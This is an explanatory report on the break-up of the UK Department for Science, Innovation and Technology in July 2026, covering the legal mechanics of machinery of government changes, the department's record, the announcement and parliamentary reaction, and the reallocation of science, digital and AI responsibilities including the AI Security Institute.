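# The break-up of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, July 2026

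## What DSIT did and how a prime minister can close a department

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was a UK government department from February 2023 to July 2026. It paid for most public research, made policy on artificial intelligence, telecoms and online safety, and in its last two years ran the government's shared digital services. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT within two days.

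DSIT's work went to three places. Science and innovation joined the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST, or DBIST in many sources). Online safety and digital services went to the culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). AI strategy went to the centre of government. According to the UK Government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC) to bring together No. 10, a second prime ministerial office in Manchester called No. 10 North, and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce inside the OPMC drives the government's overall AI strategy. The AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), the state body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, also moved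 to the centre.

British officials call it a machinery of government change when a prime minister creates, closes, renames or re-divides departments. Burnham did not need an Act of Parliament before breaking up DSIT.

### Departments and secretaries of state

A department is a body of civil servants who work for a minister. It has a headquarters and a budget but no legal personality of its own, according to the *Cabinet Manual* (2011), the executive's guide to the rules it works under. Ministers promised Parliament an update to the Manual in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to the 2011 edition, powers generally rest with the minister in charge, and officials exercise them in that minister's name. The shape of departments therefore tends to follow the division of duties among ministers, and to change when a prime minister reallocates those duties.

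Most departments have a secretary of state at their head, a senior minister who sits in the Cabinet. In law there is only one office of Secretary of State, which a dozen or more people hold at once. Acts of Parliament usually give a power to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, so any holder of the office can use it. In practice each keeps to the business the prime minister has assigned them, though one can still act for another. Parallel Parliament's *Secretary of State* quotes Sir John Simon, who recalled in 1936 that when he was home secretary during the First World War, the War Office asked him to sign Lord Kitchener's papers while Kitchener was abroad.

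When a department closes, this doctrine allows most of its duties to pass to other ministers. For example, an Act might give "the Secretary of State" a duty to approve a regulator's code of practice. If the technology secretary has been performing that duty, the culture secretary can take it over on the day the prime minister says so, without any change to the wording of the Act.

Parliament has given some powers to a named minister, such as the Lord Chancellor, or to the Treasury, and no other minister may use them until legislation transfers them. Changes that affect bodies outside the ministerial departments may need a full Act, according to the Manual.

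The prime minister's authority to divide work among ministers comes from convention and the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without a grant from Parliament. Under paragraph 7.1 of the Ministerial Code, which each prime minister issues, the prime minister is responsible for the overall organisation of the executive and for allocating functions between the ministers in charge of departments. Nick Thomas-Symonds (2026) cited this paragraph in *Ministers*, a written answer he gave as a Cabinet Office minister that May.

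MPs have objected to the breadth of this power. In the 2006–07 session the Public Administration Select Committee's *Machinery of Government Changes* called for a stronger parliamentary safeguard. The UK Government (2007) replied that a prime minister must be able to reorganise "without undue delay", and that Parliament already had three ways to hold ministers to account: the written ministerial statement, in which the prime minister explains the change to Parliament without a debate; the duty of ministers and senior officials to account for public money; and the orders that transfer functions in law.

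Money is probably the firmest of these limits, since ministers can spend only for purposes that Parliament has authorised. Statute also caps paid ministers at 109 and ministers in the Commons at 95, which limits how many departments a prime minister can find ministers to lead. The other checks are courtesies. The Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, advises the prime minister on the change. The Cabinet Office publishes an explanatory document, and ministers usually agree to appear before any select committee examining how the change is going.

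### What the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 adds

A prime minister's announcement moves responsibility, but it does not change who is named in leases, contracts or pending court cases. The *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975* allows those changes through Orders in Council, a form of secondary legislation that the monarch makes on ministers' advice.

Section 1 allows an order to transfer functions from one minister to another, to let two ministers exercise a function concurrently, or to dissolve a department and distribute its minister's functions. Such an order, known in Whitehall as a transfer of functions order, can also transfer property, rights and liabilities. Section 2 covers the more common case, in which business passes from one secretary of state to another. An order under section 2 can make a secretary of state a "corporation sole", which means the office itself is a legal person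 and can own property regardless of who holds it. It can also substitute one secretary of state for another in contracts and legal proceedings. An order under section 1 cannot raise the limits on ministerial salaries or on the number of ministers in the Commons.

If a power belongs to a specific minister, the order has to come before the change. If it belongs to "the Secretary of State", the Manual says that the government can usually make the change at once and the order can follow. DSIT opened on 7 February 2023, but *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), the order that put that year's changes into legal form, did not come into force until twelve weeks later.

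Parliament usually plays a small part. Most orders under the Act become law when ministers make them, and either House can then vote to annul them. Officials call this the "made negative" procedure. The UK Parliament's *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 All work packages*, a register of such orders, shows that the 2025 order on digital government followed this procedure.

Section 5(1) sets much stricter requirements for an order that dissolves a department. Ministers must lay a draft, and each House must present an address to the monarch asking for the order. The *Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (Dissolution) Order 2002* followed that route and records both addresses. The agriculture minister held statutory functions in his own title, which had to be transferred by law. But when a secretary of state runs a department, most of its powers already belong to every other secretary of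 state. The prime minister can move its work to other departments and use section 2 to deal with the property and contracts.

On that reading, DSIT could close without a dissolution order or the approval of either House. The Act does not state this explicitly, but section 5(5) supports it by leaving the prerogative over ministers' functions intact.

### Science's six departments since 1995

Prime ministers use the power often. In *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, Anne White and Dunleavy (2010) defended it as a useful tool. They noted that it is also political, because the list of departments sets the framework for Cabinet membership and changing it lets a prime minister signal priorities to voters. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, put the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity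 while staff adjust.

Science has moved between departments more often than most subjects. Until 1995 the Office of Science and Technology, part of the Cabinet Office, was responsible for it. Six departments have held it since.

| Department responsible for science | From |
|---|---|
| Department of Trade and Industry | July 1995 |
| Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills | June 2007 |
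| Department for Business, Innovation and Skills | June 2009 |
| Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) | July 2016 |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | February 2023 |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) | July 2026 |

Some recent departments have been short-lived. The innovation and universities department, created in 2007, lasted two years, and DSIT lasted almost three and a half. Four of the six departments in the table are business departments under various names, so Burnham returned science to the type of department that has most often held it.

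Digital policy has a shorter history but has also moved repeatedly between departments. The culture department had "Digital" in its title from July 2017 to February 2023, according to Claire Penketh of BCS, the professional body for computing. The word returned to the title in July 2026.

### How DSIT grew

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, created DSIT as one of four changes he announced together. Civil Service World reported at the time that he had broken up BEIS, which Theresa May had assembled six and a half years earlier. Energy got its own department, business merged with trade, and DSIT combined science with the digital half of the culture department. The rest of the culture department concentrated on the arts, media and sport.

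Sunak gave his reasons in the UK Government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023). Science and technology had become central to the economy and daily life, and the culture department's digital side had grown a great deal in response. The paper gave DSIT six priorities. Several concerned research: spending public money where the UK was already strong, attracting more private investment, turning discoveries into companies, and continuing to work with scientists abroad. DSIT was also to spread innovation through public services. The rest concerned legislation and regulation, including bills on data protection and digital markets, an approach to regulating AI, and the remaining stages of what became the Online Safety Act. So from the start, the department both promoted the technology industry and wrote many of the rules for it.

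Keir Starmer's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, kept DSIT and gave it a third job. On 24 July, Starmer moved three units into the department from the Cabinet Office (Hansard, *Machinery of Government*, 2024). The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds and sets standards for the government's shared online services. The Central Digital and Data Office handled digital strategy across departments, and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence builds AI tools for the public sector. Starmer wanted one department to have both digital delivery and the means of influencing private innovation, and described DSIT as "the digital centre of government".

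DSIT next took over government cyber security, also from the Cabinet Office. Starmer (2025) argued in *Machinery of Government*, a statement of 3 June, that cyber expertise belonged inside GDS, where it could make public services more resilient.

DSIT later absorbed two of its own executive agencies, which are units that belong to a department but have their own management. It absorbed Building Digital UK, which subsidises broadband in places that commercial networks do not reach, on 1 November 2025, and the UK Space Agency on 1 April 2026. These dates come from DSIT's accounting officer system statement (DSIT, 2026), which sets out who answers to Parliament for which public money. The statement lists one further transfer, of responsibility for severe space weather, which came from the energy department on 1 December 2025. The government announced that transfer on 17 December.

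### Budget, staff and public bodies

DSIT spent £15.5 billion in 2025–26, about 5 per cent under budget, according to its annual report and accounts (DSIT, 2026). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research funding, accounted for £9.65 billion, or 62 per cent. Another £2.04 billion went on membership of two European Union programmes, Horizon for research and Copernicus for earth observation. The Space Agency spent £756 million and Building Digital UK £498 million.

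GDS was small beside these, at £396 million, but £619 million was planned for the following year. The department's day-to-day spending doubled in a year, from £545 million to £1.1 billion. More than nine-tenths of the total was still capital, the category in which the government counts most research funding.

Whoever took over science also took over a multi-year funding settlement. The government had promised £86 billion for public research and development over the four years from April 2026, of which £58.5 billion was in DSIT's budget. UKRI was to receive £38.6 billion and AISI £240 million.

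The core department employed an average of 3,831 full-time equivalent staff in 2025–26, up from 2,974 the year before. The wider group had 17,805, of whom 13,655 worked for non-departmental public bodies, which are separate legal entities with their own boards and employees. A sponsor department funds each body, oversees it and answers for it in Parliament. When the sponsor changes, the body and its employment contracts can continue as before, so the hard part of closing DSIT was dealing with the core staff.

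DSIT had 14 public bodies for the year, according to the accounts, before the two absorptions took full effect. These are the main ones that remained in July 2026.

| Public body | Legal form | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI | Non-departmental public body | Distributes most government research funding |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Non-departmental public body | Funds high-risk research |
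| Information Commissioner's Office | Non-departmental public body | Enforces data protection law |
| Met Office | Executive agency | Forecasts weather and studies climate |
| Intellectual Property Office | Executive agency | Grants patents and registers trade marks |
| Ofcom | Statutory corporation | Regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety |
| Ordnance Survey | Public corporation | Maps Great Britain |
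| National Physical Laboratory | Public corporation | Maintains measurement standards |

AISI is missing from the list because it was never a separate body. Both AISI and GDS were part of the core department, so a prime minister could move either by announcement.

DSIT's founding paper of 2023 left Ofcom with the culture department. DSIT later counted Ofcom among its own bodies, but the two departments shared its oversight until July 2026, as James Ball (2026) explains in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*.

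### DSIT's reputation before July 2026

Technology companies liked having one department to deal with. Before 2023, responsibility for their concerns was spread across Whitehall, according to the Institute of Directors' *After DSIT*. DIGIT reported that two lobby groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, wrote to Burnham in July 2026 that DSIT gave them "a single front door" and a champion in the Cabinet. Both groups had an obvious interest in keeping that access.

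In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop, who writes for the Institute for Government, reached a similar view from outside the industry. She considers DSIT's creation a rare reorganisation with a clear logic, because it put related subjects together and showed other countries that Britain took them seriously. Its officials could look at AI alongside other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's own use of them. She concedes that the department had little influence in Whitehall at first, and that taking on digital government in 2024 caused problems with senior recruitment and repeated restructuring.

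DSIT could point to many achievements in the accounts. AISI reported that it had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over a hundred technical staff. GOV.UK One Login, the single account for government services, had about twelve million user accounts. Gigabit broadband reached 86 per cent of premises by July 2025, exceeding the 85 per cent target, and mobile coverage met its target a year early. Much of this work began before DSIT existed, so the department deserves more credit for carrying it through than for starting it. Research and development fell from 2.96 per cent of GDP in 2020 to 2.64 per cent in 2023, but the figures end in the year DSIT opened, so they are little help in judging its record.

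Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, gave a more mixed verdict after the closure. According to Ball, he said DSIT had not been "an unqualified success". The faults he listed included "low morale, perpetual restructuring, leadership questions", slow progress in key policy areas, and too much deference to American technology companies and AI hype. Before Burnham took office, a Labour source told the Financial Times that DSIT had not been "firing on all cylinders", a remark repeated in Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup*.

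DSIT's own accounts support Freeguard on both morale and restructuring. The 2025 staff survey gave an engagement score of 58 per cent, down from 61 the year before and well below the civil service average of 65. The government's internal auditors rated the department's controls "moderate", the second of four grades, and cited the series of machinery of government changes, turnover at the top and a redesign of the whole organisation. They added that experienced people had left and that the controls had become less stable as a result. In November 2025 the department registered a new principal risk, that it would fail to deliver its priorities on time, and rated it red.

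The charge of slow progress is harder to settle. DSIT hit its broadband and mobile targets, but only 5.2 per cent of civil servants worked in digital roles in March 2025, against a goal of 10 per cent by 2030. DSIT was also accused of deferring to American firms. It announced a partnership with Google Cloud to replace old government systems and train up to 100,000 civil servants, which shows a close relationship but does not prove undue influence.

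Some of these weaknesses came from reorganisation. In three years DSIT's managers had merged staff from several departments, taken in GDS and the cyber teams, and absorbed two agencies. The department ran separate whistleblowing policies inherited from the Cabinet Office, BEIS and the culture department until it adopted a single one in September 2025. Dunlop complains that Burnham closed DSIT just as it was getting past this reorganisation. The accounts came out on 14 July 2026, six days before Burnham took office, with £17.3 billion of spending planned for the year ahead.

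## Deciding and announcing the break-up

The plan to close DSIT became public on Friday 17 July 2026, three days after the department published its accounts, when the Financial Times reported that Burnham, who was about to become prime minister, was considering abolishing it. According to *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (Ingham, 2026), officials had been told to draw up plans to close the department and divide its work between the business and culture departments. A Labour source told the Financial Times that "it needs to be mainstreamed", apparently meaning technology.

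On Saturday 18 July, the lobby groups techUK and the Startup Coalition wrote an open letter calling closing DSIT "the wrong change at the wrong time" and asking Burnham to strengthen technology leadership at the centre of government instead (The Stack, *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise*, 2026). University leaders also objected, as did Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI, and Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI (Times Higher Education, *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*, 2026).

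### From 20 to 27 July

The King asked Burnham to form a government on Monday 20 July. That evening the Government published its new appointments in batches in *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). By the last update of the night, at 23:18, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, was on the list of departures. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had a post in a "Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport", which had not existed that morning. The new titles revealed part of the reorganisation before any minister had explained it. The details had apparently not been settled, because by the following night Narayan's second department was the business department instead.

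Sources differ on when Patrick Vallance, the science minister, left. Huxiu's *上任第二天，英国新首相裁掉了科技部* (2026), a Chinese article on the closure, dates his resignation to 20 July and reports that he gave personal reasons and offered to go on advising. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) carries a photograph of him that day at a royal visit to a Cambridge laboratory. The Government did not add him to its list of departures until 22:41 on 21 July, but peers had already spoken of his resignation in the House of Lords earlier that day. Most likely he resigned on the 20th and the Government updated its list a day later, when it also added several other ministers below Cabinet rank.

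The closure had been confirmed by 09:40 on Tuesday 21 July, according to The Stack. Jonathan Reynolds, the new business secretary, defended it on BBC radio that morning. Around midday, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) still treated the future location of GDS as unresolved. The formal announcement was a written ministerial statement to the Lords in the name of Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House. Huxiu reports that the changes were to take effect that day where possible. Peers questioned a minister about them the same day.

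The Government published its fact sheet on 22 July and corrected it on 27 July, changing the new business department's abbreviation from DBIST to BIST. By then a minister had used DBIST in Parliament and much of the press had adopted it, so both forms are still in use.

### Where the idea began

People familiar with the discussions told the newspaper City AM that the decision began inside the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then approved it. No. 10 and DSIT both refused to comment. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* also quotes Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, as saying that "it came from the cabinet secretary". Johnson attributed the decision to resentment among senior civil servants, who he said had "always been a bit annoyed" that Starmer moved GDS and two other digital units out of the centre of government and into DSIT in 2024.

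The account of who drafted the plan is plausible. The Cabinet Secretary normally advises a prime minister on such changes, so the paperwork would probably be in the Cabinet Office whoever had the idea. The suggestion that officials there wanted to recover lost responsibilities is less convincing. The Cabinet Office gained AI strategy but gave up digital identity policy and several other responsibilities, and GDS, the main unit it had lost in 2024, went to the culture department. Johnson is an open critic of the closure, and City AM's other sources are anonymous.

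### What went where

Burnham reorganised the Cabinet Office and regional policy at the same time as he closed DSIT, so the fact sheet covers all three changes. The table below follows the fact sheet and adds where UKRI and the Sovereign AI Fund would go. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, a Cabinet Office minister, told peers both destinations when she answered for the Government in the Lords on 21 July. The Government had announced the fund in April with £500 million.

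| Responsibility | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Science and innovation policy | DSIT | BIST |
| UKRI | DSIT | BIST |
| Sovereign AI Fund | DSIT | BIST |
| Telecoms | DSIT | DCMS |
| Online safety, including disinformation | DSIT | DCMS |
| Government Digital Service | DSIT | DCMS |
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI adoption in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI Security Institute | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
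| Digital identity policy | Cabinet Office | DCMS |
| Office for the Impact Economy | Cabinet Office | DCMS |
| Investment Security Unit | Cabinet Office | BIST |
| Office for Equality and Opportunity | Cabinet Office | Housing department |
| Public Sector Fraud Authority | Cabinet Office | Work and pensions department |
| Civil service recruitment, pensions, vetting and other shared services | Cabinet Office | OneGov Delivery Agency (new) |
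| Local growth and devolution strategy | Housing department | No. 10 North |
| Local economic growth policy | Treasury | No. 10 North |

The Government's fact sheet left out much of DSIT's work, including which minister would now be responsible for data protection, the Met Office and the Intellectual Property Office. The Government also described inconsistently where AISI would go. In the fact sheet, AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, while Anderson told peers that it would be part of the OPMC.

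### The Government's argument

Ministers argued in the written statement, the fact sheet and the Lords that technology is not a separate sector of the economy, and that other departments neglected science and AI while these had a department of their own. They concluded that the work belongs inside departments that can use it.

Baroness Smith wrote in the statement, which Ball quotes, that "technology and innovation are not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of all future industry, culture and public services. George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister at DSIT, agreed. He told Times Higher Education that research had to be embedded across the whole economy and foreign policy, and that the country needed more than "an AI deep-tech department focused on Google". His examples were satellite manufacturing in Glasgow, semiconductors in south Wales, advanced manufacturing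 in Sheffield and agricultural technology in Norwich.

Clifford, by contrast, thought technology was at a critical moment "as an economic and national security issue", and that the country needed its senior science and technology officials working on that. The techUK letter likewise described a sector growing at 10 per cent a year. Technology is both an industry, with its own companies, investors and regulators, and something every other industry uses. Its widespread use does not settle whether it needs a department, since public spending also runs through all of government and people usually treat that as a reason to have a Treasury.

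Ministers were also vague about what they meant by "technology", a word that no longer appears in any department's name. One peer asked Anderson where quantum computing and cyber security would sit now that science and technology had been separated. She replied that the Government's plans were all about "AI-enhanced reindustrialisation", and conceded that people often use "AI" as shorthand for technology or science.

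The claim about neglect was the most contentious. According to Hansard's *Lords Chamber* (2026), Anderson told peers that other departments had not treated science and AI as they should because the two sat "separate and away from the rest of government". As evidence, she said peers had asked her and her colleagues about AI every month, whatever subject they had come to discuss. This shows that AI touches every minister's work, but not that departments had neglected it or would have paid it more attention without DSIT. Anderson gave no example of a department that had neglected it.

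Lord Waldegrave, a former science minister, disagreed with Anderson about the effect of closing DSIT. He argued that creating the department had promoted the idea that science must permeate every department, and that closing it sent the opposite signal. He and the Government both wanted science to have that wider role, but they disagreed about whether a separate department helped. Anderson called his point interesting and repeated that AI should be at the heart of government. An article in The Spectator Australia similarly argued that having a department for technology had shown entrepreneurs and foreign governments that Britain was serious about technology. Burnham also sent a signal by letting the AI minister attend Cabinet. The effects of such signals are hard to measure, and the reactions that the Science Media Centre collected from researchers were mixed.

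Outside supporters make a stronger case for the neglect argument. Greg Clark, who was science minister in 2014–15 and later ran the business department, wrote that "government has too many silos" and that reuniting science with business could make the whole more powerful. Diana Beech, a former DSIT adviser who is now a professor of higher education policy, described how a silo might do harm. She told Times Higher Education that scientists under DSIT had become "a little too comfortable" making their case to people who already agreed with them, and that in a department devoted to growth they would have to show what research does for productivity and prosperity.

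Beech's account at least describes a mechanism, and it fits Dunlop's admission that DSIT had little influence over other departments at the start. A proper test would compare how those departments used science before and after 2023. The Government included no such comparison in the fact sheet.

The last step was to place each function where it could have "the most direct impact", in the fact sheet's words. This approach works best for science. BIST is meant to support an idea from basic research through to a growing company, with closer links to the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund, two public bodies that finance investment. A Labour peer told Anderson that the country was brilliant at innovation and "hopeless at adoption", with British inventions going abroad for the money to develop them. Past experience is also mildly encouraging. Nick Hillman, a former special adviser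 on universities and science, considers the years from 2009 to 2023, when science sat in the business department, "a pretty happy" precedent. Hillman (2026) writes in *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster* that a big department has more weight around the Cabinet table.

A minister's influence in Cabinet helps science only if the minister uses it for science. Johnson told City AM that in the business department science would have to compete with workers' rights, steel and industrial strategy, and would not "get a look-in". Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee on science, innovation and technology, raised a related concern about all the receiving departments. She saw merit in embedding technology across government, but warned that departments with full workloads "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need" (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading'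 other departments, committee chair warns*).

Hogarth and Clifford objected mainly to the disruption. Hogarth wrote that reorganisations "basically distract departments for a year" and that a government that put growth first would not start one. He added that DSIT was one of the departments "visibly delivering", and listed the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, AISI, the AI Hardware Plan and the Sovereign AI Fund. Both men had a stake in DSIT, because they had worked closely with the governments that built it and Hogarth's institute was part of it. Their objection still stands even if ministers were right about where each function belongs, because the new arrangement has to improve on DSIT enough to make up for the lost time, which is harder the better DSIT was working.

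The Government did not apply the principle of embedding consistently. It put science in the business department but moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, away from the departments that run industries and services. Anderson explained that the Cabinet Office exists to co-ordinate policy across government. That is a reasonable argument for centralising AI, but it is close to the opposite of the argument for embedding science.

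Putting GDS in the culture department is harder still to explain, because GDS works for every department and the culture department has no more use for it than the others. The fact sheet's justification is that culture and technology are inseparable, and that the old boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media have disappeared. This is a good reason to put telecoms and online safety next to media policy, but it has little to do with building shared online services for government.

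### Keeping, merging or splitting DSIT

Dunlop thinks Burnham should have kept the department and, if he doubted that it could work effectively, given it the backing it lacked. That would have spared staff another transition when they had just finished several. But DSIT would still have depended on a prime minister's interest, and its problems with morale and leadership would have needed attention whatever it was called. Atif Syed, the founder of a company called Wootzano, was curious to see what would replace DSIT. He thought it needed "a serious overhaul", though Burnham could have ordered one without abolishing the department.

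Some early press reports predicted that DSIT would be merged whole into the business department. That would have kept people who worked on supply chains, research and regulation "under the same roof", which was what Johnson valued most. The Government had merged its innovation and universities department into the business department in the same way in June 2009. *Lords condemn ‘retrograde’ department merger* (Attwood, 2009) reports that peers called that merger "shameful and retrograde" and complained that the new department's acronym had no letter for universities. Hillman now looks back on the arrangement with some approval, so first reactions to a merger may be a poor guide to how it turns out.

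The main drawback of a full merger was that Reynolds would have had to answer for online safety and the Government's websites as well as for trade, steel and employment law. Money was less of a consideration, because the split, much like a full merger, leaves the business department mostly paying for research. Times Higher Education reports that DSIT's annual budget was about £14 billion and the business department's was £4 billion. Most of DSIT's money went to UKRI.

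Burnham chose to split the department three ways, which Dunlop describes as mostly a return to the arrangements before 2023. Each part now sits beside related work, but departments have to co-ordinate more. Lord Vaizey, a Conservative peer, raised this problem in the Lords on 22 July, asking whether China, if it wanted to co-operate on AI, should call the minister at the business department, the culture department or the Cabinet Office, or the prime minister's AI adviser (Westminster Brief, *Lord Vaizey of Didcot*). Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that people who work in technology policy would have to speak to "three times as many people" and rebuild their relationships. She expected technology policy to recede for a while, and thought this might not be a bad thing after six breathless years.

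Some would have divided the work differently. Vaizey wanted GDS back in the Cabinet Office. Clark would have added universities to the business department, because the education department still oversees teaching while BIST oversees research. Hillman shares that reservation and writes that the split has caused confusion. He found it "painfully obvious" which department had written which parts of a policy paper on skills published the previous October.

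Ministers seem to have settled the structure before the policy. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon pointed out that British public spending on AI was roughly 0.3 per cent of what the leading companies were spending that year. He asked Anderson whether the reorganisation reflected a decision to concentrate on a few areas where Britain had an advantage. She answered that the prioritisation "will come in the coming days". Hillman complains that Whitehall reorganisations are often a way to avoid hard policy, because they suggest that change is under way before anyone knows what it will be. He and Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026) conclude that ministers' ability and influence matter more than the structure.

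### How Parliament learned of it

The House of Commons had already adjourned for the summer when Burnham took office, but the Lords sat for another week (Hansard Society, *Parliament Matters Bulletin*, 2026). The written statement therefore went to peers, and only they could question a minister about it in the chamber. They did so on 21 July through a private notice question, which lets a member of the Lords raise an urgent matter at short notice. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked the question (Lords Whips, *Oral Questions*, 2026).

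Clement-Jones asked what would happen to AISI, the Sovereign AI Fund, GDS and UKRI, and which single department would own AI safety and regulation. During the session, Anderson said where all four bodies would go, but she did not name a single department for AI regulation. Burnham was still appointing ministers as she spoke, and she told peers she could not discuss any appointments, "including my own".

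Most of the questions were critical. Lord Tarassenko, who sits with no party, called the transition unnecessary and asked how AISI would keep its momentum. Vaizey called the abolition "a phenomenal waste of time", although he was delighted by Narayan's promotion. Lord Krebs wanted an assurance that UKRI would not cut basic research any further. A few Labour peers welcomed the change, and one hoped it would bring science into every part of government.

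Lord Deben, a Conservative, asked the last question, which was whether Anderson was embarrassed that the House had only been able to discuss the matter through a private notice question. He called this "a disgrace". Anderson replied that the Government had tabled a written statement, "as is normal", and answered a private notice question, which was also normal. She said she was not embarrassed by her Government but very proud of it.

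She was right about the form of the announcement, since Starmer had also used written statements for his changes to DSIT in 2024 and 2025. The timing is harder to defend. By the time peers received the statement, newspapers had been reporting the closure for four days, the new departments' names were in the appointments list, and Reynolds had discussed the merger on the radio. Anderson acknowledged that some peers had not had a chance to read the statement.

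As soon as the questions ended, Lord True, the Conservative leader in the Lords, moved a motion to allow a short debate the next day on all of the new Government's announcements. He reminded peers that the Ministerial Code requires ministers to make their most important announcements to Parliament first when it is in session. He said he could find only one earlier prime minister, in 1963, who had taken office during a Commons recess without having stood at the previous general election.

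A Liberal Democrat spokesman answered that the Lords had held no such debate for any of the last three Conservative prime ministers. He added that a Commons committee with a Conservative chair had concluded in January that this part of the Code might need modernising, and that the Government had agreed in June to revise it. He preferred a debate in September. True replied, according to Hansard, that Boris Johnson, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak had all gone promptly to the Commons to answer questions. This complaint is more substantial, because the Government had used an ordinary procedure when MPs could not follow it up.

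In 2010 the Institute for Government recommended that prime ministers separate reorganisations from reshuffles and wait for Parliament to approve large changes before making them. Hillman thinks this would have allowed a proper conversation about whether the new departments made sense. But because the Commons was away, waiting for a vote would also have left DSIT's staff for weeks in a department that everyone expected to close.

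Onwurah wrote to the secretaries of state to ask when each DSIT team would complete its move, when ministers' final portfolios would be published, and whether digital infrastructure and online safety would still have dedicated ministers. She asked for replies by 21 August. She complained in Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that, a fortnight after Burnham took office, there was still no "detailed statement" of what the abolition would mean in practice.

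## Moving AI policy and the AI Security Institute to the centre of government

Burnham split AI policy into more parts than any other area of DSIT's work. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the public sector's use of AI, and the AI Security Institute. BIST took the investment fund for AI companies, the computing infrastructure, and responsibility for getting businesses to use AI. A team that builds AI tools for civil servants reportedly went to DCMS. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in two departments, covers most of this work with the help of a new AI Taskforce.

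### Where each part went

The work that moved to the centre includes AI strategy and public sector adoption. Strategy mostly involves setting priorities and persuading other departments to follow them. Adoption is more practical, and involves helping hospitals, job centres and councils use AI.

A press release of 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, confirmed that AISI would move to the OPMC. The fact sheet had named the Cabinet Office, but the difference hardly matters because the two overlap. Narayan's official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists AISI among his Cabinet Office duties, along with an AI Economics Institute that he oversees jointly with the Treasury.

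The same profile gives Narayan a longer list of duties in BIST, including "AI policy", data infrastructure, semiconductors, robotics and AI for science. The list also includes AI Growth Zones, which are areas the government has chosen for data centres, and the AI research resource, a pool of publicly funded computing for researchers. The business department is therefore responsible for both computing infrastructure and AI adoption across the economy.

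The Sovereign AI Unit and its £500 million fund, which invests directly in British AI companies, also went to BIST. A minister told the Lords in June that the fund was part of a £1.6 billion programme, with the other £1.1 billion going to an AI hardware plan, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When peers questioned Baroness Anderson on 21 July, Lord Vaizey said he understood that only £100 million of the fund had been allocated, and asked her to guarantee the other £400 million within two years. She would not commit to a date, but said she had "nothing to suggest that we will not be spending every penny of it" (Hansard).

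There is a good case for putting the fund in BIST, which already works with the state's other investors in business. The move also separates the people who invest in AI companies from those who test AI models for danger. Under DSIT both worked for the same secretary of state, who might have wanted a company to do well while needing an honest account of its risks. The separation is only partial, because Narayan is the minister for both.

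Responsibility for AI adoption is harder to divide. The Cabinet Office is responsible when a hospital uses AI, and BIST is responsible when a factory does, although both may use the same software. Departments also remain responsible for AI in their own sectors, so the health department shares responsibility for the hospital's use of it.

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence does the kind of adoption work that the Cabinet Office now leads. But Ball reported in July that Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of GDS, said DCMS would oversee it. If so, the unit that promotes AI in public services would have to ask another department for some of the engineers it needs.

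| Responsibility | Department | Minister |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Cabinet Office | Narayan |
| AI in the public sector | Cabinet Office | Narayan |
| AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office (within the OPMC) | Narayan |
| AI policy | BIST | Narayan |
| AI in business | BIST | Narayan |
| Data centres, research computing, semiconductors | BIST | Narayan |
| Sovereign AI Unit and fund | BIST | Narayan |
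| AI incubator | DCMS, reportedly | Not listed under Narayan |
| AI regulation | Not named in either of Narayan's lists | Narayan in practice |
| AI and copyright | Not named in either of Narayan's lists | Unclear |

### Kanishka Narayan's post

Narayan is Minister of State (Minister for Artificial Intelligence), a post he holds jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST. Minister of state is the middle of the three ministerial ranks. For the previous ten months he had been a parliamentary under-secretary at DSIT, one rank lower, responsible for AI and online safety. He gave up online safety when he took the new job.

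Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends Cabinet but is not a full member. He is the first AI minister to attend, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. He can take part in the discussion, but he does not have a secretary of state's authority over a department or control of its spending, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. If he wanted to move money from data centres to research computing, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, would make the final decision. He also works under more senior ministers in the Cabinet Office.

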